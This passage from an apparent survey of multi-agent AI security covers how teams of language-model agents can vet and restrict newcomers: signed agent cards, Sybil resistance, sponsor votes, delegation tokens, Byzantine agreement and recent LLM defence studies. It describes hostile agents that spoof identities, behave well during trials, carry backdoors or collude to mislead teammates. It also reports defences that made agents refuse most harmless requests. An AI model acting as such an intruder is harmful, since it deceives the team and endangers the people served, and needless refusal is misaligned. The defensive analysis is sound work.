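Entry is also the most important time to check agents if the relief team behaves like the teams in Yan's experiment, where most of the damage appeared as soon as the members read the false testimony. A second check could also make alarms much more reliable. In the example with 10,000 newcomers, suppose the organisation re-examines the 585 flagged agents with a method that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm 81 attackers and about 25 honest agents, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct instead of 15%. However, 19 of the 100 attackers would now get through instead of 10. Asking the border authority directly whether the crossing is open might count as an independent check. Having another language model reread the customs agent's messages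 probably would not, since the same convincing lie could mislead both models.

Concentrating checks on the newcomer might also avoid some of the harm in the kitchen experiment, where every agent was looking for someone to blame. Heo and colleagues recommend raising sensitivity selectively rather than everywhere. But an entry check will not expose a sleeper agent that behaves well until later. It also depends on the orchestrator's developer recording each admission, since A2A doesn't. And if the customs agent hires its own inspector, the orchestrator may not detect the new arrival.

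## Deciding who may join

The relief team's orchestrator has found a customs agent and must decide whether to admit it. Admission control is the checks and decisions that determine whether an agent may join a team. A check can cover who the agent is, who answers for it, what software it is running, or whether it can do the work safely. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. A real company can prove its name and still run a model with a backdoor, and an agent with excellent customs knowledge may belong to a thief. A validator such as SECCARD can screen the agent's card for manipulative text beforehand, but this screening doesn't answer any of the four questions.

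### Who the agent is

Most identity checks use a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's operator keeps one key private and publishes the other. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

Before signing an agent card under A2A, the provider puts the file into a standard form with its fields in a fixed order. Otherwise, two files with the same content could produce different signatures. The client rebuilds this form and checks the signature with a public key, according to an explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation. The signature identifies the key and includes the web address where the client can get it.

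An attacker can use that address to mislead a careless developer. The attacker writes a card in the name of a well-known freight company, signs it with their own key, and gives an address where the client will find that key, so the signature is mathematically valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, therefore recommends a trust policy that specifies which issuers the client accepts, how it obtains their keys, which algorithms it allows, and what happens when someone withdraws a key or a card.

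When a developer turns on verification, AG2 checks cards from a registry or local cache as well as freshly fetched ones. A card needs only one valid signature, so a provider changing keys can sign with both the old and new keys. However, anyone who steals the old key can forge cards that pass verification until clients stop trusting that key.

Even if a card is genuine, the program that answers the orchestrator's calls may not be the one the card describes, because, as Red Hat points out, nothing inherently ties the two together. Inside a company, engineers can make this link with workload identities. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard, gives each running program a name within its organisation's "trust domain" and a short-lived certificate to prove it. Before issuing the certificate, a local service checks details of the program, such as which account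 started it and which software image it came from, against an administrator's entry.

This suits the four agents that the relief organisation runs itself. The customs agent belongs to the freight company's trust domain. The two organisations can agree to accept each other's certificates, but the freight company's administrator still decides which program may use the customs agent's identity.

A decentralised identifier, or DID, needs no such administrator. The agent's operator generates the keys and publishes a document listing the public keys, and whoever can sign with the private key controls the identifier. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four protocols, one of which, ANP, builds its identity layer on DIDs. With a DID, the relief team could recognise the same customs agent next month, even on a different server.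 But the team would not learn from the DID who operates the agent, and one operator can generate thousands of identifiers in minutes.

An identifier also protects a team only if software checks it. In the A2ASecBench tests, spoofing almost always succeeded on ANP despite its identity layer. Anbiaee and colleagues found that MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, doesn't require a check that a tool comes from the intended provider. An agent connected to several servers can therefore run the wrong provider's tool.

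### Who answers for it

If the vaccines go missing, the relief organisation will want to know whom it can hold responsible. A verifiable credential, which is a signed statement that an issuer makes about the holder of an identifier, can help. For example, the national customs authority could certify that a company is a licensed broker. The company's agent presents the credential and uses its own key to prove that it didn't copy the credential from someone else. The orchestrator can check both signatures without contacting the authority.

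The orchestrator still has to decide whether to trust the issuer, since an attacker can set up one with an official-sounding name. And a broker's licence is evidence about the broker, not the software it runs.

*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, would let an agent reveal only parts of a signed card. The issuer signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each field. The agent discloses the fields it chooses, and the recipient hashes them and compares the results with the signed hashes. A broker could prove that it has a licence without revealing the rest of its card. But an agent could also hide an inconvenient ability this way, which would amount to capability cloaking with a valid signature. The orchestrator should therefore decide in advance which fields a candidate must reveal.

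An approved list is simpler. Someone at the relief organisation investigates a provider, signs a contract with it and records its agent. If the list records the provider's public key as well as its web address, an attacker who breaks into the provider's website and replaces the card will also need the private key to impersonate the agent. But somebody has to foresee which agents the team will need. The relief team did not expect to need customs advice, so a strict list might leave it without a customs agent.

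None of this helps if the orchestrator accepts whatever a newcomer claims about its authority. After its year of tests, Microsoft recommended that operators issue verifiable credentials when they set up an agent, and that orchestrators reject self-declared roles. This would stop a licensed broker's agent from posing as the customs authority.

Software also has to enforce these rules. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested CORAL, a protocol that supports team formation with decentralised identifiers, reputation records on a blockchain, and payments held in escrow. They considered the architecture robust but found authentication and authorisation failures at the gateway server in the public implementation. They also tested ACP, a protocol in which message signatures are optional, and found integrity failures and data leaks when the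 configuration was not strict. These security tests don't show how often an orchestrator would admit a hostile agent.

### What software it is running

A provider could pass every identity check and then replace its agent with a different version. Remote attestation is designed to reveal this. A security chip in the provider's server computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads, and signs the list of hashes with a key that the chip protects. Any change to the program changes its hash, so the relief organisation, or a verifier it trusts, compares the hashes with those of an approved version.

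This works only if someone has examined the approved version and found it safe, which is hard to do with a language model. The honest freight company's backdoored model, for example, would match its approved hash because nobody has altered the file since the attacker added the backdoor.

Many agents are small programs that send text to a model on another company's servers. Attestation of the program doesn't cover the model, which makes most of the decisions, or what the agent reads later, such as text planted on a web page.

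### Whether it can do the work safely

In a trial task, the orchestrator gives a candidate some work and checks the result before admitting the candidate. The relief organisation has no customs expert to judge the answers, but it may have records of past shipments, including which permits they needed and which crossings were open. It can ask the candidate about those shipments without revealing anything about the current one.

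A short trial is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gives wrong answers 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions correctly. To rule out an error rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, the orchestrator would need about 300 correct answers in a row.

Both figures assume that the agent behaves the same way after the trial, but an attacker can do the trial honestly and misbehave later. Yu et al. (2008), in *SybilGuard*, raise this objection to reputation systems in networks of computers that store each other's files. A hostile participant can behave well at first, and destroying someone's backup typically does much more damage than storing it was worth. Trials are therefore better at finding incompetent agents than at finding patient attackers. The orchestrator can make deception harder by mixing questions with known answers into the real work, so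 that the agent can't tell when the trial has ended. Some of these questions should involve vaccine shipments, in case the agent misbehaves only with those.

### Standards in use and standards in draft

Several of these mechanisms have published standards. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) approved its standard for decentralised identifiers in 2022 and version 2 of its standard for verifiable credentials in 2025. Companies use SPIFFE in cloud systems. An IETF document from 2023 describes a general architecture for remote attestation. None of these standards is specific to AI agents.

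A2A version 1.0 specifies how to sign cards but keeps signing optional. The vendor Lumar's page on adoption, *A2A agent card*, lists A2A cards as in use on agent platforms from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but says Lumar could not verifiably identify any publisher on the open web. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 valid cards on the open web. The results may differ because no one could establish who published those cards. Neither result shows how many clients check signatures.

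Standards work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Agent-SD-JWT* is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expires after six months unless someone renews it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in February 2026. The paper invites comments and sets no requirements.

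### One attacker, many newcomers

The relief team has only one source of customs advice, so it could admit a second customs agent and compare the advice of the two. This helps only if different people control the agents, and in a Sybil attack one person controls both.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), examined whether a computer can tell strangers apart on a network without a trusted authority. He distinguished an entity, the participant that really exists, from the identities it presents. One way to test whether two identities belong to different entities is to give them work that a single entity could not do alone. For example, a newcomer receives a random number *y* and has to find *x* and *z* such that

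hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) ends in *n* zero bits,

where the bars mean joining the numbers together. Each additional bit doubles the work of finding a solution, while checking one takes a single calculation.

Such puzzles only limit how many identities an attacker can present. The team has to set a puzzle that its weakest honest candidate can solve, so an attacker with *ρ* times that candidate's computing power can present *ρ* identities. For example, an attacker who rents 100 times the computing power of a small customs broker could pose as 100 brokers.

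Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle for one identity after another and gain admission for any number of them. Teams that add members during a task can't meet this condition, because their members arrive at different times. A test of storage space can continue after admission, since the team can keep asking a member for pieces of the data it is supposed to hold, but this would tie up most of an honest member's storage.

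Douceur concluded that a large system can't realistically prevent Sybil attacks without an authority that vouches for identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that about half of the papers it reviewed proposed certification or stated the problem without solving it. Certification works only if the authority gives each entity exactly one identity, and the survey notes that Douceur offered no method to ensure this.

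Systems can depend on such an authority even when their designers don't think of it as one. Douceur describes a storage network that derived identities from internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocates the addresses. A2A often ties an agent to a web domain, so the price of a domain limits how many agents an attacker can present, but domains are cheap. ClawHub's one-week minimum age for accounts delays an attacker but does little to limit the number of identities, since the attacker can open 100 accounts on the same day and wait a week for all of them.

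### What honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied what happens to cooperation when people can drop a bad reputation by changing their name. In its model, players are repeatedly paired at random. Two players who cooperate earn 1 point each. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Players can see how each name has behaved, but not who is using that name.

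If names are permanent, the players can punish a cheater at the next meeting, and everyone may do best by cooperating. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, return as a newcomer and cheat again, earning 2 points each time. One solution is for newcomers to accept bad treatment from established players at first. A player who cheats then gains 1 extra point, but returns under a new name and loses 1 point at the next meeting instead of earning 1. Cheating therefore means losing 2 points to gain 1, and isn't worthwhile unless the player is likely to leave before the next meeting.

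Friedman and Resnick proved that, when names are free and there is a small rate of mistakes or malice, no stable arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers are put at a disadvantage because others can't distinguish them from cheats returning under new names. The paper describes an online support group for parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor. The group began to verify that members were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

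The relief team has a harder problem than the players in this model. Dues deter people who want to keep playing, but an attacker may want to divert only one shipment of vaccines.

An entry fee can deter even an attacker who plans to join only once. Suppose a successful attack is worth $100,000. If 34% of attempts get an agent admitted, the fee would have to exceed $34,000 per attempt to make attacking unprofitable. If only 0.37% do, it would have to exceed $370. This assumes that every admitted agent succeeds and that the attacker wants only money. However, as Friedman and Resnick note, fees also exclude participants who expect to gain little. A small broker in the flooded region might be unable to pay even a refundable deposit, although it may know the border better than any international company.

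Friedman and Resnick also propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A certificate provider would give each person a single pseudonym for each setting, without revealing the person's real name to other participants. An expelled attacker could not then return under another name, and honest newcomers would not need to pay dues. For agents, the provider would have to ensure that each operator received only one pseudonym per setting, the same difficulty certification faces in Douceur's work.

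### Sponsors and votes

Existing members can also decide who joins. *Admission Control in Peer-to-Peer* (Saxena, Tsudik and Yi, 2003) describes a procedure for groups of computers that have no central server. A candidate obtains the group's charter, which states the rules, and sends the members a signed request to join. Members who approve reply with signed votes. Once the candidate has enough votes, it receives a certificate that it can show to anyone as proof of membership.

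The charter can require a fixed number of votes or a share of the current membership, such as 30%. A share adjusts to the size of the group, but someone has to know the current number of members. Saxena and colleagues suggest an authority whose only job is to keep count. In an agent team, the orchestrator could keep the count.

Suppose the relief team's four honest members each judge the customs agent separately, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly endorsing an attacker. That is close to the share of suspicious web cards that GPT-5.5 missed. If one endorsement is enough, the attacker gets in unless all four members refuse:

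1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If the team requires three sponsors, then exactly three members or all four have to make the mistake:

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.4%.

If an intruder is already on the team and endorses every accomplice, a second attacker needs only two of the four honest members to err, which happens 5.2% of the time. The table also shows how often an honest specialist would get in if each of the four members had an 80% chance of endorsing it.

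| Sponsors required | Attacker admitted, no intruder inside | Attacker admitted, one intruder inside | Honest specialist admitted, no intruder inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 34% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 41% |

If joining requires three sponsors, each intruder admitted makes it easier for the next to get in. Once two are in, a third has a 34% chance of being admitted, and the three can then admit anyone they like. Douceur proved more generally that if a group accepts anyone with *q* endorsements, *q* attackers inside it can bring in an unlimited number of false identities.

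Attackers can also make repeated attempts if new identities are easy to create. If an attacker sends 100 candidates under different names and each has a 0.37% chance of being admitted, the probability that at least one gets in is about 31%. A vote therefore protects the team much better if the team also limits how often the same operator can apply, which requires a trusted source of identity.

### When the sponsors share a model

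The 0.4% depends on members making their mistakes independently. If all four run on the same language model and read the same agent card, a card that deceives one will probably deceive the others. In the extreme case, they always reach the same verdict. Each member still wrongly endorses an attacker 10% of the time, but now all four do it together, so requiring three sponsors gives the attacker a 10% chance instead of 0.4%. If the members share a verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the attacker's chance is

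0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.37% ≈ 5.2%,

which is the same risk as having an intruder among the voters.

Yang and colleagues warn that agreement can seem like stronger evidence than it is when it comes from shared models, context or sources. An attacker can exploit this by testing cards on a copy of the model until one works and submitting only that card.

Using several different models should help somewhat. In Liu and colleagues' debate experiments, text that almost always persuaded a Llama 3 partner rarely persuaded a Vicuna one, although those agents were not voting on admission. Different models could still be wrong for the same reason if they all rely on the candidate's card. It would be better if members gathered different evidence. One could look up the broker's licence, another could ask a previous client, and another could set a trial task.

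Ko and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange signed "trust snapshots", which would let newcomers carry over trust without disclosing private logs. An honest customs agent could then bring a record from its earlier teams. But an attacker's agents could write favourable snapshots for each other, so the relief team should count only snapshots from organisations it already knows.

A record of who voted also helps after a mistake. If the customs agent turns out to be an intruder, the relief team will want to know who endorsed it and on what evidence. In the simplest method that Saxena and colleagues tested, each member signs its vote separately, which identifies every sponsor. Two of their more complex methods combine the votes into one signature of constant size but hide who voted.

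### Measuring the checks

Ko and colleagues propose three metrics for teams that form dynamically, all of which an operator can calculate from logs or test records.

- Group volatility is the rate at which agents join or leave in a given period.
- On-boarding trust is the share of agents that pass checks of their identity and behaviour, including tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment), before deployment.
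- Policy consistency is the share of updates to members' access rights and keys that the operator completes before a set deadline.

The paper suggests that low volatility, high on-boarding trust and perfect policy consistency together indicate that membership changes are not weakening security. It also proposes that an operator could set limits, such as stopping a task if a metric falls below 0.9. It reports no tests of whether these metrics predict attacks.

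The metrics would be easy to misread. If on-boarding trust counts all applicants, rejecting an attacker lowers the score and making the tests easier raises it. All three metrics would look excellent if an attacker behaved well in the sandbox. Low volatility could also mean that the team turns away the specialists it needs.

Counting how many attackers and how many honest specialists the team admits would be more informative. An operator could do this by sending in harmless imitation attackers and genuine specialists. Ko and colleagues suggest a similar test for a different problem, injecting artificial anomalies and timing how long the system takes to notice them.

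### The price of strict admission

Suppose that 1% of newcomers are malicious, as in the earlier example, and that 10,000 apply to teams like this one. With one required sponsor, about 34 of the 100 attackers get in, and the teams turn away 16 of the 9,900 honest specialists. With three required sponsors, fewer than one attacker gets in on average, but the teams turn away about 1,790 honest specialists. The stricter rule excludes about 52 more honest agents for each extra attacker it stops. That may be worthwhile for vaccines, where a single intruder could ruin the shipment, but probably not for advice on how to stack tents.

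Entry checks will probably exclude small firms' agents more often than those of large companies. Large companies can more easily get credentials, servers that support attestation and a record with well-known clients. A local customs broker may have none of these, even if only that broker knows which road is flooded.

Strict checks also take time. Saxena and colleagues added their procedure to two existing systems for group communication and file sharing, and measured how long a new member took to join. Even with the slower methods and as many as 30 required votes, joining took a few seconds at most on 2003 computers, but they concluded that the advanced signature schemes were not ready for practical use. They did not test whether members could recognise an attacker.

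The cryptography would probably be the quickest part of checking an applicant. Running a trial, contacting a previous client or waiting for the border authority to confirm a licence could take minutes or days, while the vaccines' shelf life runs down. If the team has no plan for these delays, an attacker who is never admitted could still cause harm by submitting many applications that all need checking.

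The relief organisation can avoid some of the delay by vetting customs agents before a flood. Approving several would keep it from depending on a single provider. During an emergency, the orchestrator would then only need to confirm that the agent is still the one the organisation approved. If the plan needed a speciality that nobody had anticipated, the orchestrator would still have to choose between a hurried check and planning without the specialist.

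## Limiting what a new member can do

If the orchestrator admits the false customs agent after a hurried check, the harm that agent can do depends on its own rights and, as Yang and colleagues point out, on the authority it can reach through other members. An agent that can't book freight is still dangerous if it can persuade the transport agent to book it.

### A restricted start

Probation gives a newcomer fewer rights than an established member. The simplest version ends after a set number of good contributions. But a short task may not involve enough contributions to expose an intruder, and a patient attacker can behave well until the restrictions end.

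The organisation could instead base the restrictions on how much could be lost. Suppose it is sending ten pallets of vaccines. The orchestrator redirects only one pallet in response to the customs agent's report until the border authority confirms it. A false report can then cause the loss of at most a tenth of the vaccines, however well the agent has behaved so far. If the report is true, the other nine pallets are delayed unnecessarily, so the rule makes sense only if confirmation usually arrives well within the vaccines' shelf life.

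Probation has to start before the team reads the newcomer's first message, because the lie in Yan's experiment did most of its damage as soon as the other agents read it. The customs agent's first report could therefore go first to the orchestrator, which would check the claims that the route depends on before passing the report on.

### Access to what the subtask needs

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires. To advise on permits, the customs agent needs to know what goods are being shipped, in what quantity, from where, to which country and when. It doesn't need the clinics' addresses, the budget or the other members' discussion. Under A2A, an outside agent sees only what the orchestrator sends, so the orchestrator's developer can set this limit without new technology. The developer also needs a rule for the agent's follow-up questions.

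Access to other services is harder to limit. OAuth is the usual standard for letting one application use a person's account on another without learning the password. The application receives an access token, a short piece of signed data that it presents with each request. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, developers who apply unchanged OAuth to agents either let the agent replay the user's own token or give it a broad, permanent key. An "on-behalf-of" token fixes part of this by naming the user and the agent separately, so a port's booking system could tell that the customs agent, not the aid worker, made a request.

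Such a token still doesn't state what the request is for. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposes one that does. It works as follows.

1. Before the task, the developer registers each agent with an authorisation server. The server stores a hash of the agent's instructions, tools and settings, along with the steps of the approved workflow.
2. When an agent wants to call a service during the task, a small software library running alongside it recomputes the hash and requests a token for the current step.
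3. The server checks the hash, the step and the record of who delegated the work to whom. It then issues a short-lived token that names all of these.
4. The agent signs its request with its own key. The service checks both the token and the signature, so another agent can't use a stolen copy of the token.

The customs agent's token might allow it only to look up tariff codes during the border-clearance step. The design also aims to stop an agent from using another's authority. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), an internet draft of the same protocol, gives the example of a low-privilege file-sorting agent that tricks a high-privilege one into changing critical system files. If the customs agent prompted the transport agent to book a lorry during a step in which the workflow allows no bookings, the server would refuse the token. But when the workflow does allow a booking, the token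 will be valid even if the reason for the booking is a lie.

Goswami built a prototype in which four agents find and repair vulnerable software. The paper reports that the prototype blocked every threatening request and added less than two milliseconds of delay, but it doesn't give the number of attempts and leaves the full results to a later publication. The prototype's agents were known in advance, because the protocol doesn't issue tokens to unregistered agents. This suits the relief organisation's four in-house specialists better than the new customs agent. To register that agent, the freight company would have to install the library and submit a new hash whenever it changed the agent's instructions. The relief organisation could avoid this by having an in-house agent hold the token and make approved requests on the customs agent's behalf.

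Agentic JWT is one of several competing designs. *AIP* (2026) proposes another and lists four internet drafts from early 2026 that each cover part of the problem. It also says that Google DeepMind's proposal (Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) came without a protocol or an implementation.

### Limits on recruiting

The customs agent may want to hire an inspection agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth was not designed to efficiently handle agents delegating to further agents. Newer proposals record each step of the delegation. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a delegation token contains the identities of the giver and the recipient, the permitted actions, the purpose, the applicable policies, an expiry time, a signature and a hash of the previous token. The first token must come from a human, and each later token must come from the recipient of the one before it. A service that receives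 a request from the inspection agent could therefore trace it through the customs agent and the orchestrator to the aid worker who started the task. The service could also refuse any token that permits more than the previous one, so the customs agent couldn't give the inspection agent rights that the customs agent doesn't have.

A team can also limit the length of the delegation chain. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording delegation, includes a maximum number of hops, but this doesn't limit how many agents can join at each hop. If every agent may add three helpers, a limit of one hop lets the customs agent bring in 3 agents, two hops allow 3 + 9 = 12, and three hops allow 39. The team therefore also needs a cap on the total number of agents added. HDP leaves the enforcement of permissions to other systems.

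The safest limit for a newcomer is probably zero hops. The customs agent would then ask the orchestrator for an inspector, and the orchestrator would run its own admission checks. But the relief organisation can't fully enforce this limit, because the customs agent can forward the cargo list to an inspector without using any of the relief team's tokens. Only the limit on what the customs agent receives helps here, because the agent can't forward a clinic's address that nobody gave it.

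### Advice without the right to change the plan

The customs agent has to influence the plan to be useful, but it doesn't need to be able to edit the plan. The orchestrator could keep the plan in a store that only it can write to, and have the customs agent submit claims in a fixed form that gives the crossing, whether it is open or closed, the time that status applied, and the source. If the orchestrator then changes the route, it records which claim it relied on.

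A lie can get past this separation through an honest member. The transport agent reads the customs agent's false report that the crossing is closed and proposes a new route in its own name, so the orchestrator sees a routine proposal from a trusted specialist. A useful rule therefore has to apply to the change, no matter who proposes it. Any change of crossing, broker or recipient could require evidence that doesn't come from the customs agent. The team could exempt changes that are easy to undo, such as moving a departure by an hour. Handing the vaccines to a broker is difficult to undo, so the evidence has to be checked before the handover.

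The orchestrator could also ask several members to approve such changes. Suppose *q* approvals are enough, *n* members can vote and *f* of them are intruders. The honest members can pass a change without the intruders' help only if

*q* ≤ *n* − *f*,

and the intruders need to mislead *q* − *f* honest members to pass a change of their own. With five voters and one intruder, the highest workable threshold is four, and the intruder has to mislead three of the four honest members. Requiring all five would give the customs agent a veto, which it could use to hold up the vaccines. If its inspection agent also gets a vote, there are six voters and two intruders. The threshold stays at four, but the attackers now have to mislead only two honest members.

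However, the team doesn't have to give newcomers a vote. If three of the four established members must approve, the attacker has to mislead three of them no matter how many helpers it brings in. This could still be easy, because the transport, warehouse and budget agents may all approve after reading the same false report. As with votes on admission, approvals are more reliable if each member looks for its own evidence.

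### How many liars a group can tolerate

In a team without a trusted orchestrator to count votes, the members have to exchange votes directly, and an intruder can tell the transport agent that it approves a change and the warehouse agent that it objects. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), where generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of the generals are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal generals end up with the same order and that, if the general who issues the order is loyal, they end up with the order that general sent.

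Three agents can't be sure of agreeing on a plan if one of them may be lying. Suppose the customs agent sends a route to the transport and warehouse agents. The transport agent receives "north", but the warehouse agent tells it that the customs agent said "south". Either the customs agent sent them different routes or the warehouse agent is misreporting what it received, and the transport agent can't tell which.

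A fourth member solves the problem. The customs agent sends its route to the transport, warehouse and budget agents, each of which repeats what it heard to the other two and then takes the majority of the three reports. If the customs agent sent "north", "south" and "north", all three end up with the same three reports and choose north. If the customs agent is honest and the warehouse agent lies, the transport agent has two reports of "north" against one of "south", and so does the budget agent if the warehouse agent tells it the same lie. In general, agreement with *f* Byzantine members requires

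*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

This is the one-third limit mentioned earlier. The relief team has five members, one more than it needs to tolerate one intruder. If an accomplice joins, the team has six members but needs seven. To tolerate *f* intruders, a team needs at least 2*f* + 1 honest members, which is three for one intruder and five for two, so each accomplice admitted raises the number of honest members needed by two. The orchestrator can keep the guarantee by not counting agents that the customs agent recruited.

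Lamport, Shostak and Pease also showed that signatures can remove this limit. If nobody can forge another member's signature and members notice when a message is missing, honest members can agree despite any number of traitors. The transport agent could then prove that the customs agent had lied by showing the warehouse agent two messages signed by the customs agent, one saying "north" and the other "south".

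### Agreement on a bad plan

The Byzantine procedure guarantees that the honest members hold the same view, but not that the view is true or the plan is good. The customs agent has little reason to contradict itself. It can falsely tell every member that the crossing is closed, and the procedure will work as designed, with all the honest members agreeing that it is closed.

Some ways of combining views limit what a liar can achieve. The median resisted the stubborn member in the earlier averaging example, and it also works when honest members disagree. Suppose four honest members want to send 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% of the cargo through port A, and the intruder can name any figure from 0% to 100%. The intruder can move the average anywhere from 62% to 82%, but the median stays between 75% and 80% because the middle of the five numbers always lies within the range of the two middle honest ones.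 Naming 0% has the same effect on the median as naming 70%, so the intruder gains nothing by exaggerating.

A median tolerates more intruders than Byzantine agreement does. If two of six members are intruders and both name 0%, the median falls only to 72.5%, which is within the range of honest views. It fails once half the members are malicious. This higher tolerance requires everyone to work from the same list of numbers. If members exchange figures directly, an intruder can send each of them a different one, and with unsigned messages the team can again tolerate only fewer than one-third malicious members.

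Members can't settle on a middle value for whether a crossing is open, because the answer is yes or no. The relief team also has only one source for this fact, so taking the median would just return that source's report.

### Tests with language models

Researchers have recently adapted these ideas to teams built on language models. The three studies below all used fixed teams and questions with known answers.

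In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had agents judge one another's answers. Each agent first answers a question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round, it reads and scores the others' answers. It discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number and only if they scored below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. An older method, CP-WBFT, asks agents to report their own confidence, so a dishonest agent can claim to be certain.

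The main test used four stronger honest agents, two weaker honest agents and one adversary. The adversary sent a weak model's answers and claimed 100% confidence in them. On 100 maths problems, the majority of honest agents ended with the right answer 78% to 79% of the time with the new method, compared with 38% to 49% under CP-WBFT. In a harder test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on maths competition problems. The majority of honest agents was right 93.3% of the time with the new method and 10% under CP-WBFT.

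The comparison overstates the new method's advantage because the adversary exploited the exact weakness of the older one. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had answered every problem correctly before any discussion, so they would have done better by ignoring everyone. Lee's filter mostly prevented harm. It did this with three adversaries among seven agents, whereas Byzantine agreement on unsigned messages would need ten members to tolerate three adversaries. The filter can work with fewer because it doesn't promise agreement and relies on agents being able to recognise a good answer.

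The method depends on reliable scoring, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can check a proof, but the transport agent can't check whether a border closed an hour ago. Lee and colleagues leave networks that change to future work. The method also needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls to a language model for *n* agents and *T* rounds, so seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls, compared with seven if every agent answers once.

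*The Consensus Trap* (2026) deals with teams in which most members are corrupted, and begins with a limit on voting. Suppose three of five agents answer A and two answer B. A may be right if two agents are corrupted, and B may be right if three are. A voting rule that treats all agents and answers alike, and uses only the final answers, can't distinguish these cases. It therefore can't be right most of the time when a minority is corrupted and also right at least half the time when a slight majority is.

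The paper's alternative is to have agents write an answer together, taking turns to add up to 100 tokens to the same text, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the others build on it. The team produces five such texts and votes on their answers. In tests with five models and six sets of reasoning problems, the corrupted agents had private instructions favouring the same wrong answer. With three or four of the five agents corrupted, joint writing beat a plain vote by 25.1 percentage points on average. For example, with three corrupted agents, Llama 3.3 scored 89.1% on an object-tracking test using joint writing, compared with 0.8% using a plain vote.

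The relief team is more likely to face one or two intruders among five or six members. In that situation, joint writing differed from a vote by only 0.1 points on average, though individual results ranged from 17 points worse to 28 points better. Ordinary debate, in which agents read one another's complete answers and then revise their own, did 5.2 points worse than a vote when one or two agents were corrupted. Joint writing also lets every member edit the text, a right the relief team would want to deny a newcomer.

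A defence can also examine what each member writes. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first made the attack stronger by having the malicious agents cooperate. These agents read one another's messages, backed an accomplice's argument when it seemed persuasive and otherwise invented a new one. The customs and inspection agents could work together in the same way. Across three models and three question sets, teams under this attack answered about 30% of questions correctly, compared with 36% when the malicious agents worked separately.

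The STAR defence has a language model check every sentence of every message. For each sentence it labels false, the model gives a confidence score and writes a correction. STAR adds up these scores for each agent. If the total exceeds a threshold, STAR inserts the corrections into the agent's message and ignores the agent's vote. This keeps the useful parts of a mostly true message, which would be lost if the agent were removed. However, because the scores are added up, a long honest report can accumulate more false alarms than a short one.

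STAR raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points across both kinds of attack. With GPT-5 Nano on a general knowledge test, it raised the score under the cooperative attack from 39% to 80%. It did less well on logic questions, where the same model's score rose from 6.5% to 41%. G-Safeguard, a defence that isolates suspicious agents, reached 52% on those questions. The checker could recognise many false statements because they were about general knowledge. To check a claim about today's border closures, it would need a current source, such as the border authority.

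### What defences cost in cooperation

A team can resist attackers by becoming less cooperative. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents started work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction designed to make the team cause an explosion. This compromised an existing member, and no agents joined or left the team. The researchers tested five OpenAI models under five conditions, with 36 runs for each combination of model and condition.

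The researchers compared two kinds of defence: an instruction to beware of suspicious messages, and a "vaccine", which is a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request. In the active version of each, the agent also acts to stop such messages from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

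| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Instructions made the team safer, but agents turned down many harmless requests. The worst case was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which prevented every explosion with active instructions but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. With GPT-3.5, active instructions made explosions more common. The vaccines barely affected cooperation. Chance could explain the differences in safety between the active vaccine and the two instructions, but not the difference between the active vaccine and no defence.

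The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures may not hold for current ones. The attack was also an openly dangerous order, and a memory of refusing one probably wouldn't help the transport agent doubt a calmly worded report about a closed crossing. The loss of cooperation matters more for the relief team, because many requests from a genuine customs specialist will look unusual to members who know nothing about customs.

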